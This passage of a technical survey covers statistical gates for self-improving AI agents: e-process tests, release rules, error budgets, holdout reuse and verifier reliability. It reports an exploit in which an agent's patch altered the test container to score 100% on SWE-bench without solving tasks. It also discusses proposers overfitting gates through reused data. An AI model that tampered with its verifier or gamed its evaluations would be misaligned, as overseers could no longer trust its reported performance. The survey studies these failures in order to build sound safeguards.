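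In the controlled setting, the starting prompt included a harmful instruction whose removal would greatly improve the agent. A good gate should commit that removal and little else. The results are averages over five random seeds, and the number after ± is the standard deviation.

| Model | Gate | Commits per run | False | Harmful | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | +57 ± 3 |
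| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | +57 ± 4 |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | +54 ± 30 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | +74 ± 4 |

With the 1.5B model, both gates ended with the same accuracy, but PACE made no unnecessary changes and used 18% fewer evaluations. With the 3B model, greedy acceptance sometimes committed an edit that badly damaged the agent, which explains the wide spread. A paired test with a fixed number of tasks also made no false commits and matched PACE's accuracy, so the only benefit this experiment shows for the betting method is that it can stop early and use fewer evaluations.

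The planted improvement was also very large. A gain of 57 percentage points on 40 problems is about 23 more wins than losses, far more than any sensible test needs. With λ = 0.5, the candidate must at some point be at least eight wins ahead to pass, which is a gain of 20 points on 40 problems. When ZayxShawn used a milder handicap, worth about 18 points, PACE gained 14 points on average. Greedy acceptance gained the full 18, but 17% of its commits were false.

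In the second setting, no large improvement was available, and the agents' answers varied randomly from run to run. These results are averages over three runs.

| Model | Greedy commits per run | False greedy commits | Change in accuracy with greedy (points) | PACE commits per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.7 | 82% | −4.9 | 0.3 |
| 1.5B | 15.3 | 72% | −3.1 | 0.3 |
| 3B | 13.3 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

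Greedy acceptance kept rewriting the prompt without improving the agent. The loss for the 1.5B model could be chance, since its standard deviation was 7 points. PACE made one commit across three runs with each of the two smaller models, and both appear to have been false. Results were similar on a second set of arithmetic problems and on multiple-choice science questions, where greedy acceptance made 12 to 16 commits per run and PACE made none.

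The difference in the number of commits is convincing, but the zero false-commit rate in the controlled setting rests on only five commits per model. The true rate could be as high as 45% by the bound used earlier for thresholds. Ville's inequality is a stronger reason to expect few false commits, but it requires that a useless candidate win no more than half of the differing tasks, which may not hold when the proposer has already adapted its edits to the same 40 problems. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the theorem does not cover this reuse. Separate confirmation data, as in Wu and colleagues' protocol, would avoid the reuse.

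The models were small and already old in 2026, and the experiments changed only prompts, so it is unclear how much the method would help larger agents that edit their own code. The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so the chance of at least one false commit grows as a run tests more candidates.

The time a test takes may matter more for larger agents. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes a coding agent designed with a similar gate for changes to its prompts and tools, but the live experiments left it out because it took too long to run.

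A strict gate can also keep an agent from improving. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, generated 288 changes to the code around a fixed model that solves data-science problems. Their gate used confidence bounds rather than an e-process, and approved a change only if the bounds showed that it helped enough on failed tasks and did not alter results too much on solved ones. It approved only two of the 288. In later tests on separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the changes met the same targets, depending on how the agent had generated them.

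The gate did not necessarily miss about 90 improvements, because the percentages are uncertain and the limit on altered results was loose enough for a change to meet both targets and still make the agent worse overall. But at least one rejected change did improve the agent. On 48 validation tasks, its fixes to failed tasks contributed an estimated 14.6 percentage points, but the lower confidence bound was 3.8, below the required 5. Repeated tests on other tasks later showed an overall gain of at least 5.6 points. Cai and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, confirming an improvement takes more test runs as the agent gets better, with the number growing at least in inverse proportion to the agent's remaining room for improvement.

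### Repeated attempts at one task

PACE tests one fixed candidate on many tasks. If a system instead keeps revising its answer to a single task until a verifier gives it a high score, a wrong answer is more likely to pass. If a wrong answer has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is about 40%. Likewise, a bad edit is more likely to be approved if the proposer can keep rewording it until a judge accepts it.

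Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, developed a rule for deciding when to release such an answer. They compare each score with those of earlier wrong answers that also scored well. The rule works as follows:

1. Run the same system on other tasks, find its wrong answers with a stronger check, and keep the scores of the highest-scoring ones as a reference pool.
2. For each new attempt with score S, calculate p = (1 + the number of pool scores at or above S) / (n + 1), where n is the size of the pool.
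3. Multiply the evidence E, which starts at 1, by a factor that is larger when p is smaller. The factor must average at most 1 if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
4. Release the current answer if E reaches 1/α. If it hasn't done so after the maximum number of attempts, abstain.

If a task is infeasible, meaning that the system cannot reliably solve it, Ville's inequality limits the chance that the rule releases anything to at most α. This assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the next score on such a task is no more likely to be high than a score drawn at random from the pool. Cho and Sun keep only high-scoring failures in the pool to make this assumption more plausible. When they included all the failures, 42% of the p-values from infeasible tasks in a separate check were at or below 0.20, more than double the theoretical limit of 20%. When they kept only the top 55% of failures,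 the share fell to 11%.

The experiment used MBPP+, a collection of short Python programming problems, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model that made ten attempts at each problem. A program's verifier score was the share of 30 visible tests it passed, and 70 hidden tests determined whether it was correct. A problem counted as infeasible if none of the ten attempts was correct. The table compares the rule with three simpler ones. The first releases an answer as soon as a single p-value is at or below α, the second when the model is confident enough, and the third when the test score is high and stable.

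| Rule | Infeasible tasks with a release (of 30) | Feasible tasks with a release (of 148) | Wrong releases on feasible tasks | Average attempt at release, feasible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated evidence, α = 0.10 | 0% | 77% | 0% | 6.3 |
| Accumulated evidence, α = 0.05 | 0% | 74% | 0.9% | 7.2 |
| Single p-value, α = 0.20 | 6.7% | 99% | 2.7% | 1.4 |
| Single p-value, α = 0.10 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
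| Model confidence | 77% | 78% | 12% | 2.0 |
| Stable score | 23% | 93% | 2.9% | 2.5 |

The single p-value rule released nothing at α = 0.10 because even a perfect score gave p = 25/171, or about 0.15. The p-value was this high because 24 of the 170 wrong programs in the pool had passed every visible test. Accumulating evidence across attempts solves this problem. On a task about Armstrong numbers, every program from the second attempt onward was correct and had a perfect score. Each one multiplied E by about 1.56, and the rule released the seventh.

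The rule abstained on all 30 infeasible tasks, which is encouraging, but this result is compatible with a true release rate of up to 9.5%, just inside the 10% limit. The rule also needs a detailed verifier. With only ten visible tests instead of 30, it released nothing at α = 0.10.

One of Cho and Sun's examples shows how the assumption can fail. On a pattern-matching task, all ten programs were wrong, and each passed 29 of the 30 visible tests. About 21% of the pool scored at least that high, so under the assumption the chance of ten such scores in a row is less than one in five million. The model probably kept repeating the same mistake, so the later scores added almost no new evidence. E still rose with every attempt and reached 5.5, and the rule abstained only because it ran out of attempts. At that rate, the rule would have released a wrong program on the 14th attempt.

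Cho and Sun also calculate how much smaller departures from the assumption weaken the guarantee. If the distribution of p-values is off by up to 1% at each attempt, and no attempt can multiply E by more than 4, the 10% limit rises to about 15% after ten attempts.

α does not limit the share of released answers that are wrong, and neither does the limit on type I error described earlier. If the rule releases an answer on 10% of infeasible tasks and 77% of feasible ones, and all its answers on feasible tasks are correct, then 2.6% of released answers are wrong when 17% of tasks are infeasible, as in this experiment, but 34% are wrong when 80% of tasks are infeasible.

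The accumulated evidence also applies to the task rather than to the answer the rule releases. On another problem, correct and incorrect programs alternated. The rule released a correct one on the ninth attempt, when E passed 10, but with a threshold of 8 it would have released an incorrect one on the eighth attempt. For a self-modifying agent, the rule is therefore better suited to deciding when to stop revising an edit. The final version still needs its own paired test before the agent commits it.

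## What happens when the same gate is used hundreds of times?

It can be reasonable for a gate to accept a candidate that is slightly worse than the incumbent in one respect, for example because it is better in another. These small losses can add up over many commits. Researchers who run drug trials call this bio-creep. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the one approved before it, the tenth may be much worse than the first. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studies the same problem in medical software that its maker keeps updating.

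### Bio-creep

In their simulations, a program classifies patients as ill or healthy. Its sensitivity is the share of ill patients it classifies as ill, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it classifies as healthy. An update is acceptable if neither measure falls by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rises. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next lowers specificity by 2.5 points and raises sensitivity by 1.25. Each update is acceptable, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

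The simulated developer proposed updates of this kind over 200 time steps. A gate that tested each update against the latest approved version, at the 5% level, approved about nine. Sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Such a decline can happen without any statistical errors, because each update can be acceptable compared with the version just before it.

Comparing every update with the original version prevents this decline but lets through updates that undo earlier progress. In a second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. The original scored only 69.7% on both measures, so almost any proposal beat it. The gate approved about 42 updates, many of which undid earlier progress, and the final version scored 74.9%. When the gate compared updates with the latest version instead, the final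 score was 80.1%.

Feng, Emerson and Simon therefore require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. The gate runs these comparisons from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. Since the candidate must pass them all, each comparison can use the full error level without raising the chance of a bad approval. With this policy, both measures ended at about 78% in the first simulation and 80% in the second.

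If a gate requires a real improvement on one fixed score, it only has to compare the candidate with the current version, because a candidate that beats the current version also beats everything that version beat. But statistical errors can still cause false commits. If each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless edit, the chance of at least one false commit in 100 useless edits is 99.4%.

### Spending an error budget

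An error budget fixes the total risk in advance and divides it among the tests. The first policy in the medical study allows an expected 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 consecutive time steps. The chance of at least one bad approval can't exceed the expected number, so it is at most 20% in each window. Each test uses part of the budget, and that part becomes available again when the test leaves the window.

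If the window never ends, the budget doesn't reset, and later tests have to be so strict that almost nothing passes. Statisticians call this alpha-death. A short window avoids it but gives a weaker guarantee. With a limit of 0.2 per 15 steps, a 300-step run could have four bad approvals on average and still stay within the limit.

The second policy allows more bad approvals as the developer proves more improvements. It limits the ratio of bad approvals to one plus the number of benchmarks, where a benchmark is an approved version that has proved strictly better than the previous benchmark. Dividing by the number of approvals would have been simpler, but a developer could exploit that rule by switching back and forth between two versions of similar quality, since every approval would raise the number of bad approvals allowed.

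The main drawback of strict policies is delay. In another simulation, which ran for 20 steps, every proposal was 4 points better than the approved version on both measures.

| Policy | Average specificity during the run | Final specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 79.0% | 80.3% |
| Test against the latest version at 5% | 77.0% | 80.2% |
| Budget that can grow with benchmarks | 75.7% | 80.2% |
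| Budget with a 15-step window | 75.3% | 80.1% |
| Keep the original | 68.2% | 68.1% |

All the gates ended at almost the same level because the developer kept proposing large improvements, which are easy to detect. An agent whose remaining improvements are small would not catch up so easily. The policies also rely on a stable ranking of versions. When the simulated versions took turns being the better one, the windowed policy did worse on average than keeping the original. Feng, Emerson and Simon acknowledge that their two budgeted policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. For developers who want both, they suggest that experts might carry out a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

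### Reusing the evaluation data

The medical policies test each update on newly collected patient data. A self-improving agent rarely has enough new data to do this. In an earlier example, detecting a small effect took about 2,400 tasks, so 300 such tests would need 720,000 fresh tasks. Most systems instead reuse one set of tasks, and their later proposals depend on earlier results from that set.

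Even a proposer that guesses at random can exploit repeated use of the gate. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and reports an exact score for every submission. An agent submits 100 sets of random answers, reverses every set that scores below 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. The vote will score about 60% on those 1,000 questions but only about 50% on any others.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, prevent this by limiting what the proposer can learn. In their method, Thresholdout, the proposer works freely with a training set but can consult a second set, the holdout, only through a program. The program compares a candidate's average score on the two sets. If the averages are close, it reports only that. If they differ, the candidate has probably overfitted the training set, and the program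 returns the holdout average with random noise added. The noise limits how much any single holdout case can influence the answers. The number of queries the program can safely answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of overfitted candidates grows no faster than the square of that size.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for the public rankings of machine learning competitions:

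1. Choose a step size η, such as one percentage point.
2. Measure the error rate of each new submission on the test data.
3. If it is lower than the best published error rate by more than η, publish it as the new best, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

If the best published error rate is 30%, a submission with an error rate of 29.4% gets a result of 30%, and one with 27.8% gets 28%. The agent that submits random answers would learn almost nothing, because few of its submissions would beat the published best by a full step.

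The proof counts the possible feedback histories. The published error rate can fall only about 1/η times, so even a long competition has a limited number of possible histories. Each history leads a given participant to a single next submission. An organizer could therefore, in principle, list every submission that might arrive and require the test data to be accurate for all of them at once.

The length of this list affects the required data only through its logarithm. With a step of 5 points and 500 submissions, Blum and Hardt's formula requires about 47,000 test cases to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the published best is within 10 points of the truth. Ten times as many submissions would require only about 58,000. Anyone with 200 tasks has far too few for this guarantee.

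The guarantee also assumes that each participant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Ten agents that each get their own feedback and share what they learn would be in the same position as one participant with ten accounts.

A gate can reveal even less than the Ladder by reporting only whether it approved the candidate. Ten such decisions still allow 1,023 different tests, because each decision can change what the developer proposes next. Dividing a 5% error budget equally among those tests would raise the number of straight wins needed for a commit from 5 to 15. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) recovers some of the lost statistical power by passing a test's share of the budget to later tests when the gate approves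 its candidate. This is safe because a correct approval uses none of the error budget, and a wrong one already makes the run count as a failure, whatever happens later.

A developer who expects every update to pass could assign the whole 5% to the first test. Each approval would carry the 5% over to the next test, but the first failure would leave nothing for the rest. Feng, Pennello and colleagues also use the similarity between successive versions, whose results on the same data tend to rise and fall together. In their experiments, these methods kept errors within the limit and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

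In practice, reuse has often done less damage than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt tested the Ladder on real submissions to a Kaggle photo-quality competition. They found little overfitting, and the Ladder's ranking did not differ significantly from Kaggle's. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues compared the public and final rankings of more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. In the same year, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models that had scored best on the old ones still did best, which suggests that years of reuse were not the main cause of the drop.

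Feng, Pennello and colleagues adopt one explanation, that developers don't deliberately use earlier results to overfit. The benchmarks were also large, with 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10. Neither reason gives much reassurance about a self-improving agent. In ZayxShawn's experiments, the greedy gate reused 40 problems, and most of its commits were false when no large improvement was available. A program that tries hundreds of edits and keeps whatever scores higher also behaves more like the agent with random answers than like a human competitor, even if nobody intends it to.

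### One budget for a whole run

Wu and colleagues combine fresh confirmation data with an error budget for the entire run. If δ is the total allowed chance of a false commit, the kth test uses the level

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

With δ = 5%, the first test has a level of 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The levels never add up to more than δ, however many tests there are, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1). When these terms are added, the second part of each cancels the first part of the next, and the total approaches 1.

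The proof that this controls the whole run is short. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is known as the union bound. If the chance of a false commit at test k is at most α_k, then

P(any false commit) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + ... ≤ δ.

The tests don't have to be independent, so later candidates can depend on earlier results. But each test must be valid given everything that happened before it, which is why the gate draws new data once the candidate is final. With probability at least 1 − δ, every commit then improves the incumbent's true score, so that score never falls. This guarantee covers only the score used in the test, and holds only while the scoring method and the source of tasks stay the same.

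The gate can draw its new data from a fixed pool, even if some items repeat, but the guarantee then covers only performance on that pool. An agent that gradually learns the pool's peculiarities could improve on it without improving elsewhere.

The budget reduces power. Two columns of the table show the chance of approving a candidate that wins 55% of its comparisons with the incumbent, with at most 512 comparisons per test. The first is for an e-process with a stake of 0.2, and the second is an upper limit for any test with the same data. The column of straight wins refers to the simple coin-flip test.

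| Test | Level | Straight wins needed | Power of the e-process | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every test at 5% | 5% | 5 | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First under the budget | 2.5% | 6 | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second | 0.83% | 7 | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 0.045% | 12 | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 0.003% | 16 | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Part of the weakness comes from the stake, since evidence at a stake of 0.2 grows only for candidates that win more than about 55% of their comparisons. A better test would help, but by the tenth attempt no test using 512 comparisons could detect this candidate even 15% of the time.

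More data can make up for the stricter levels. By a formula from Wu and colleagues for tests of fixed size, about 1,800 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting this candidate at the 5% level. The same chance requires about 3,300 comparisons at the tenth test's level and about 4,500 at the hundredth's. The budget is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the amount of data per test can't grow. A team that knows it will run at most 40 tests can also give each one a level of 0.125%, which is less strict than the declining schedule from the sixth test onward.

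Wu and colleagues prove that a gate limited to a fixed number of win-or-loss comparisons per test will make only finitely many commits, even in an endless run with endless improvements to find. The proof gives no useful estimate of when the commits stop. Starting a new budget would allow more commits, but the original budget's limit would no longer cover the whole run.

### What the experiments found

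The main experiment used a small numerical problem in which the true effect of every change was known. A program estimated the areas under 36 curves by dividing each into intervals, and its score was the share of estimates within a set tolerance, which was 0.001 for these results. It started with 16 intervals, and each proposal changed that number. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 40 rounds each. Each proposal first went through a quick screen on eight tasks, and some policies then required a longer confirmation test.

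| Policy | Runs with a false commit | Final score | Evaluations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| Screen, then confirmation at 5% per test | 0% | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| Screen, then confirmation with a run-wide budget | 0% | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| Reject everything | 0% | 47.2% | 0 |

Confirmation eliminated the false commits, all of which came in runs that included a harmful false commit. It required about 8.9 times as many evaluations and raised the final score by less than two points. The budget made no visible difference, since testing each change at 5% did just as well with slightly less work. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the quick screen alone made no false commits, so confirmation only added work.

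The demonstration with an image classifier had just two rounds. In each, the gate drew 25,000 images at random from a confirmation pool. The first candidate was right on 3,941 images that the incumbent got wrong, and wrong on 954 that the incumbent got right, so the gate committed it. The second gained 0.43 points on development data, but on the confirmation images it corrected only 401 of the incumbent's errors and made 405 new ones, so the gate kept the incumbent. On separate audit images, the first commit raised accuracy from 65.4% to 77.4%, and the second candidate would have added only 0.04 points.

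Each confirmation took about half a minute of computation, compared with about four hours for all the training. Careful testing can therefore add very little computation for a classifier, but it may take the largest share for an agent that needs several minutes per task. Two rounds are far too few to measure an error rate, and a plain 5% test would have made the same two decisions. Wu and colleagues no longer count the two commits in an earlier 40-proposal run as certified, because they could not confirm those commits from the surviving results.

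### When an edit changes the tasks

Editing an agent can change the situations it later meets. Sengupta's system, SEA, adds a correction for this to the gate of Statistical Gödel Machines. It takes a lower bound on the candidate's gain and subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the candidate's and the incumbent's score distributions. If the incumbent's scores seem to be drifting, the gate also widens its margin of error. SEA's error budget declines at a similar rate to that of Statistical Gödel Machines. At the hundredth test, it allows about 0.0007% instead of 0.0005%.

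Sengupta leaves open whether the limit on false commits still holds when an agent generates its own proposals and its edits change its tasks. The penalty depends on how strongly edits affect the tasks, and a developer has to supply a value for that effect because the system can't reliably estimate it while running. The gate also allows each commit to lower the score slightly, so bio-creep can occur again. If the allowance were one percentage point, 20 commits could in principle lower the score by 20 points without breaking the rule.

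The experiments provide little evidence about the gate. In the one run that tested it alone, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent had the same effective configuration as in a control run. It solved 36 of 52 software problems, compared with 29 in the control run. That seven-problem difference must be chance, and it is larger than the five-problem gain that Sengupta attributes to the full system with the same model.

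### Weighing repairs against breakage

Cai and colleagues consider separately the tasks that the current agent fails and those it solves. Let Z be the share of tasks it fails. Let F be the candidate's gain on those tasks, as a share of all tasks, and let D be the average size of the change on solved tasks, whether up or down. Then

overall gain ≥ F − (1 − Z)D.

The last term treats every change on a solved task as a loss, so the true gain may be larger.

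Suppose the spreadsheet agent solves 140 of 200 tasks, which makes Z 0.3. The gate requires a gain of 8 points from failed tasks, or 16 tasks, and allows a change on at most 5% of solved tasks, or 7 tasks. The overall gain is then at least

0.08 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.045,

or 9 tasks. The gate only has estimates of these quantities, so the rule also subtracts their margins of error. If F, D and Z each have a margin of 2 points, the guaranteed gain is

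0.08 − 0.02 − (0.7 + 0.02) × (0.05 + 0.02) = 0.0096,

or about one point. With margins of 3 points, the result is negative and the gate cannot commit. Margins this small require thousands of tasks, so a test on 200 would not be nearly enough.

The guaranteed gains add up over a run. If ten commits each guarantee at least one point, the final agent is at least ten points better than the first, with 95% probability. For this to hold, the chances of a wrong margin at each step must total no more than 5%. This is another error budget, and the proof again uses the union bound. If users' tasks change during the run, the total guarantee shrinks by the amount of the change.

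As the agent improves, there are fewer failures left to repair and more solved tasks to break. Suppose it now solves 192 of the 200 tasks. Even a perfect candidate could gain only 8 tasks, but a 5% change on solved tasks could break 9.6 of them, so the gate can't approve any candidate, however good. With a 5% allowance and no measurement error, the gate reaches this point at a success rate of about 95%. If the margins of error reduce the guaranteed gain by another 6 points, it does so at about 90%.

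The rule creates this ceiling, so the agent may still be finding improvements when it reaches it. Cai and colleagues give a second rule that replaces the full 5% allowance with the candidate's measured losses plus a margin of error. A candidate that repairs four of the last eight failures and breaks nothing can then pass if the measurements are precise enough. In one construction, the required numbers of tasks and runs per task each grow with the inverse square of the remaining room for improvement. When the agent has halved its failure rate, confirming the next gain may take about four times as many tasks and four times as many runs per task.

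### Limiting errors per decision or per run

A team can limit the chance of a false commit in each decision or across the whole run. Suppose an agent makes 300 proposals, of which 30 are equally large improvements and the rest are useless. Each test has enough data to detect an improvement 80% of the time at the 5% level. The limit for the whole run is also 5%, divided equally among the 300 tests.

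| | 5% per decision | 5% per run |
|---|---|---|
| Level of each test | 5% | 0.017% |
| Expected improvements committed (of 30) | 24 | 4 |
| Expected false commits (of 270) | 13.5 | 0.05 |
| Data per test for 80% power | As assumed | About 3.2 times as much |

The per-decision limit gives the better result on the same data unless a false commit does at least about 1.5 times as much harm as an improvement does good. If the useless edits change nothing, the per-decision limit is clearly better.

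Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off in further simulations of 40 rounds each. The run-wide budget reduced the share of runs with any false commit from 3–4% to at most 0.2%. But nearly all the false commits it prevented had no effect, and at most one run in 2,000 had a harmful commit under the per-decision limit. When the larger improvements were worth 0.25 on an artificial scale, runs committed 5.0 improvements each under the run-wide budget, compared with 5.4 under the per-decision limit. When the largest were worth only 0.10, runs under the run-wide budget committed 0.3 instead of 1.3, and their final gain was about a quarter as large.

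A run-wide limit is easier to justify when one bad commit can do lasting damage, such as deleting records or weakening the checks on later edits. The average number of false commits then matters less than the chance of having any. A per-decision limit also gives less protection as a run gets longer. With 3,000 useless proposals, it would allow 150 false commits, and even harmless false commits make an agent's instructions longer and harder to review. If data is easy to get, as it was for the image classifier, a team can use the run-wide limit and still find most of the improvements.

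The choice doesn't have to be the same for every change. A team could keep a small run-wide error budget for edits that affect permissions, stored data or safety checks, and test each wording change at 5%. It would have to sort the edits by what they can affect before seeing any results, and the proposer should not influence the sorting. For routine edits, limiting errors within a recent window, as the medical policies do, would keep the gate from getting stricter indefinitely.

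## How independent and how accurate must the verifier be?

Significance tests and error budgets protect a gate against a lucky sample of tasks, but not against wrong verdicts. If the spreadsheet agent's test program gives full marks to a file with the wrong total, running ten times as many tasks only makes the evidence for a bad edit look stronger.

### Three meanings of independence

A verifier is independent only if the proposer can't alter it or its records, hasn't seen the confirmation data, and doesn't make the same mistakes as the verifier. A system can meet any two of these conditions and fail the third.

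Several benchmarks for coding agents ran the verifier where the agent could tamper with it. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two similar benchmarks without solving any task. The official tests ran in a container that the agent's patch could modify, and the scoring program accepted the container's output without checking it. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, prevents this by restricting what a proposal can express. In one part of Soni's system, a proposal can change only policy rules, such as a threshold, and cannot refer to the code that evaluates it.

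Reusing evaluation data is harder to notice. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) used a loop to rewrite the instructions of an airline customer-service agent based on its failures on 30 training tasks. They added deliberately weakened versions and picked the best of eight by its score on the same 30 tasks. The chosen version scored 20 percentage points lower on 20 new tasks, even though the verifier was their trusted reference. They attribute about 11 points to picking the version that happened to do best on the training tasks, and 9 to the new tasks being harder for every version. With so few tasks, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and there was no gap on a second set of tasks, from retail.

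### How often models share mistakes

A second model helps a gate only where it is right and the first is wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If they picked wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they would agree a third of the time. This rate is substantially higher among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Some of the agreement may be unavoidable, since some wrong answers are closer to the truth and so more plausible. Upgrading both the proposer and the judge may leave fewer errors that one can catch in the other.

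Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured this overlap among judges. They took 5,003 judgments that people had already made, such as ratings of essays and chatbot replies, and gave the same material to three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. They also tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. On Jev's most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if errors were independent. For Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three vendors made the same errors too, so escalating uncertain verdicts to them gained little accuracy.

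Suppose a judge wrongly approves 90 of 900 bad edits. A second judge with the same error rate and independent errors would let through 9 of those 90. If it instead repeats 90% of the first judge's errors, it would let through 81.

Some of the overlap may come from the instructions. On graded scales, the judges agreed with each other more than with the human ratings, and most of them rated the work lower than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that rating conventions missing from the written criteria could cause this. If so, a clearer rubric might help more than adding another judge.

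A model is probably the least useful verifier of its own work. In one of the comparisons described earlier, repeating the questions did little to expose Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors. A check that uses different evidence, such as opening the finished spreadsheet and recalculating the totals, is more likely to catch errors that rereading the same text would miss.

### What a pass establishes

| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
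|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The stated property holds in every case the formal model covers | Anything outside the property or the model |
| Test suite | The candidate gave the expected results on the tested inputs | Other inputs, and behavior that no test examines |
| Simulator | The agent reached an accepted result in a simulated environment | Differences between the simulation and real use |
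| Model judge | A model rated the output as acceptable | Errors it shares with the proposer, and criteria it ignores |
| Person | A reviewer found the change acceptable | Whatever the reviewer did not read or understand |

Test suites can reject correct solutions and accept wrong ones. When 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for OpenAI, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed the screening. A year later, other researchers found that 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

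Zhang and colleagues examined τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. A language model plays the customer, and a program then compares the company's database with the correct final state and sometimes checks the agent's messages. For each of 146 tasks, they ran solutions they knew to be right or wrong. On 89 tasks, the program judged every solution correctly. On another 33, it accepted at least one near miss, such as a solution with one step missing, and on average it caught only 53% of a task's near misses. On the remaining 24, the correct solution leaves the database unchanged, and on 23 of those an agent that did nothing got full marks. An edit that made an agent less willing to act would not lower its score on these 23 tasks.

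People also disagree with each other. In six of the collections that Rao and Callison-Burch used, a human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters only 51% to 73% of the time, so one reviewer's approval of a subjective change, such as a friendlier tone, is weak evidence.

### Proof as a gate

A gate that accepts only checked proofs can tolerate a very unreliable proposer. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model hallucinates in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model can try again. The checker is a small program that experts have verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing.

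In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem describe applying this to 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to find crashes. The team restated the expected outcome of these tests as mathematical properties of the compiled programs. Anthropic's model Claude then wrote proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof checker verified them.

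EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports proofs that each of 239 test programs exits normally for every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. The proofs apply to single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V processors, with a mathematical model of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.

Testing could not establish this, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰ possible inputs of 100 bytes. But the proofs don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never call, or versions compiled for other processors. They also don't rule out wrong results. A spreadsheet library could satisfy the no-crash property and still always add up the wrong column. *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), also from Anthropic, notes that violations of a program's implicit rules rarely trigger the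 failures that automated tools detect.

A proof can show that a program's results are correct if somebody specifies what they should be. Google DeepMind did this for the security of libsignal, the reference implementation of the encryption protocol in the Signal messaging app. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* that their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which the core of the proof checker Lean accepted. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust, or about one line for every 250 lines of proof. This makes review far easier, but a mistake in the trusted lines could leave a valid proof of the wrong statement. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has therefore moved from proving to specifying and modeling.

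Proof suits narrow changes to a self-improving agent, such as adding a file reader that must never crash. A test is still needed to show whether the file reader helps users. If the search for a proof fails, the gate should abstain.

### Measuring verifier strength

Wang and Qi define verifier strength as the Matthews correlation between a verifier's verdicts and those of a trusted reference on the same cases. Let TP be the number of good cases the verifier approves, TN the bad cases it rejects, FP the bad cases it approves and FN the good cases it rejects. Then

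σ = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

Perfect agreement with the reference gives 1, unrelated verdicts give 0, and consistently opposite verdicts give −1. Suppose two verifiers judge 100 attempts at a task, 90 of which are good.

| | Approves everything | Looks for faults |
|---|---|---|
| Good attempts approved (of 90) | 90 | 78 |
| Bad attempts approved (of 10) | 10 | 2 |
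| Accuracy | 90% | 86% |
| Strength σ | 0 | 0.5 |

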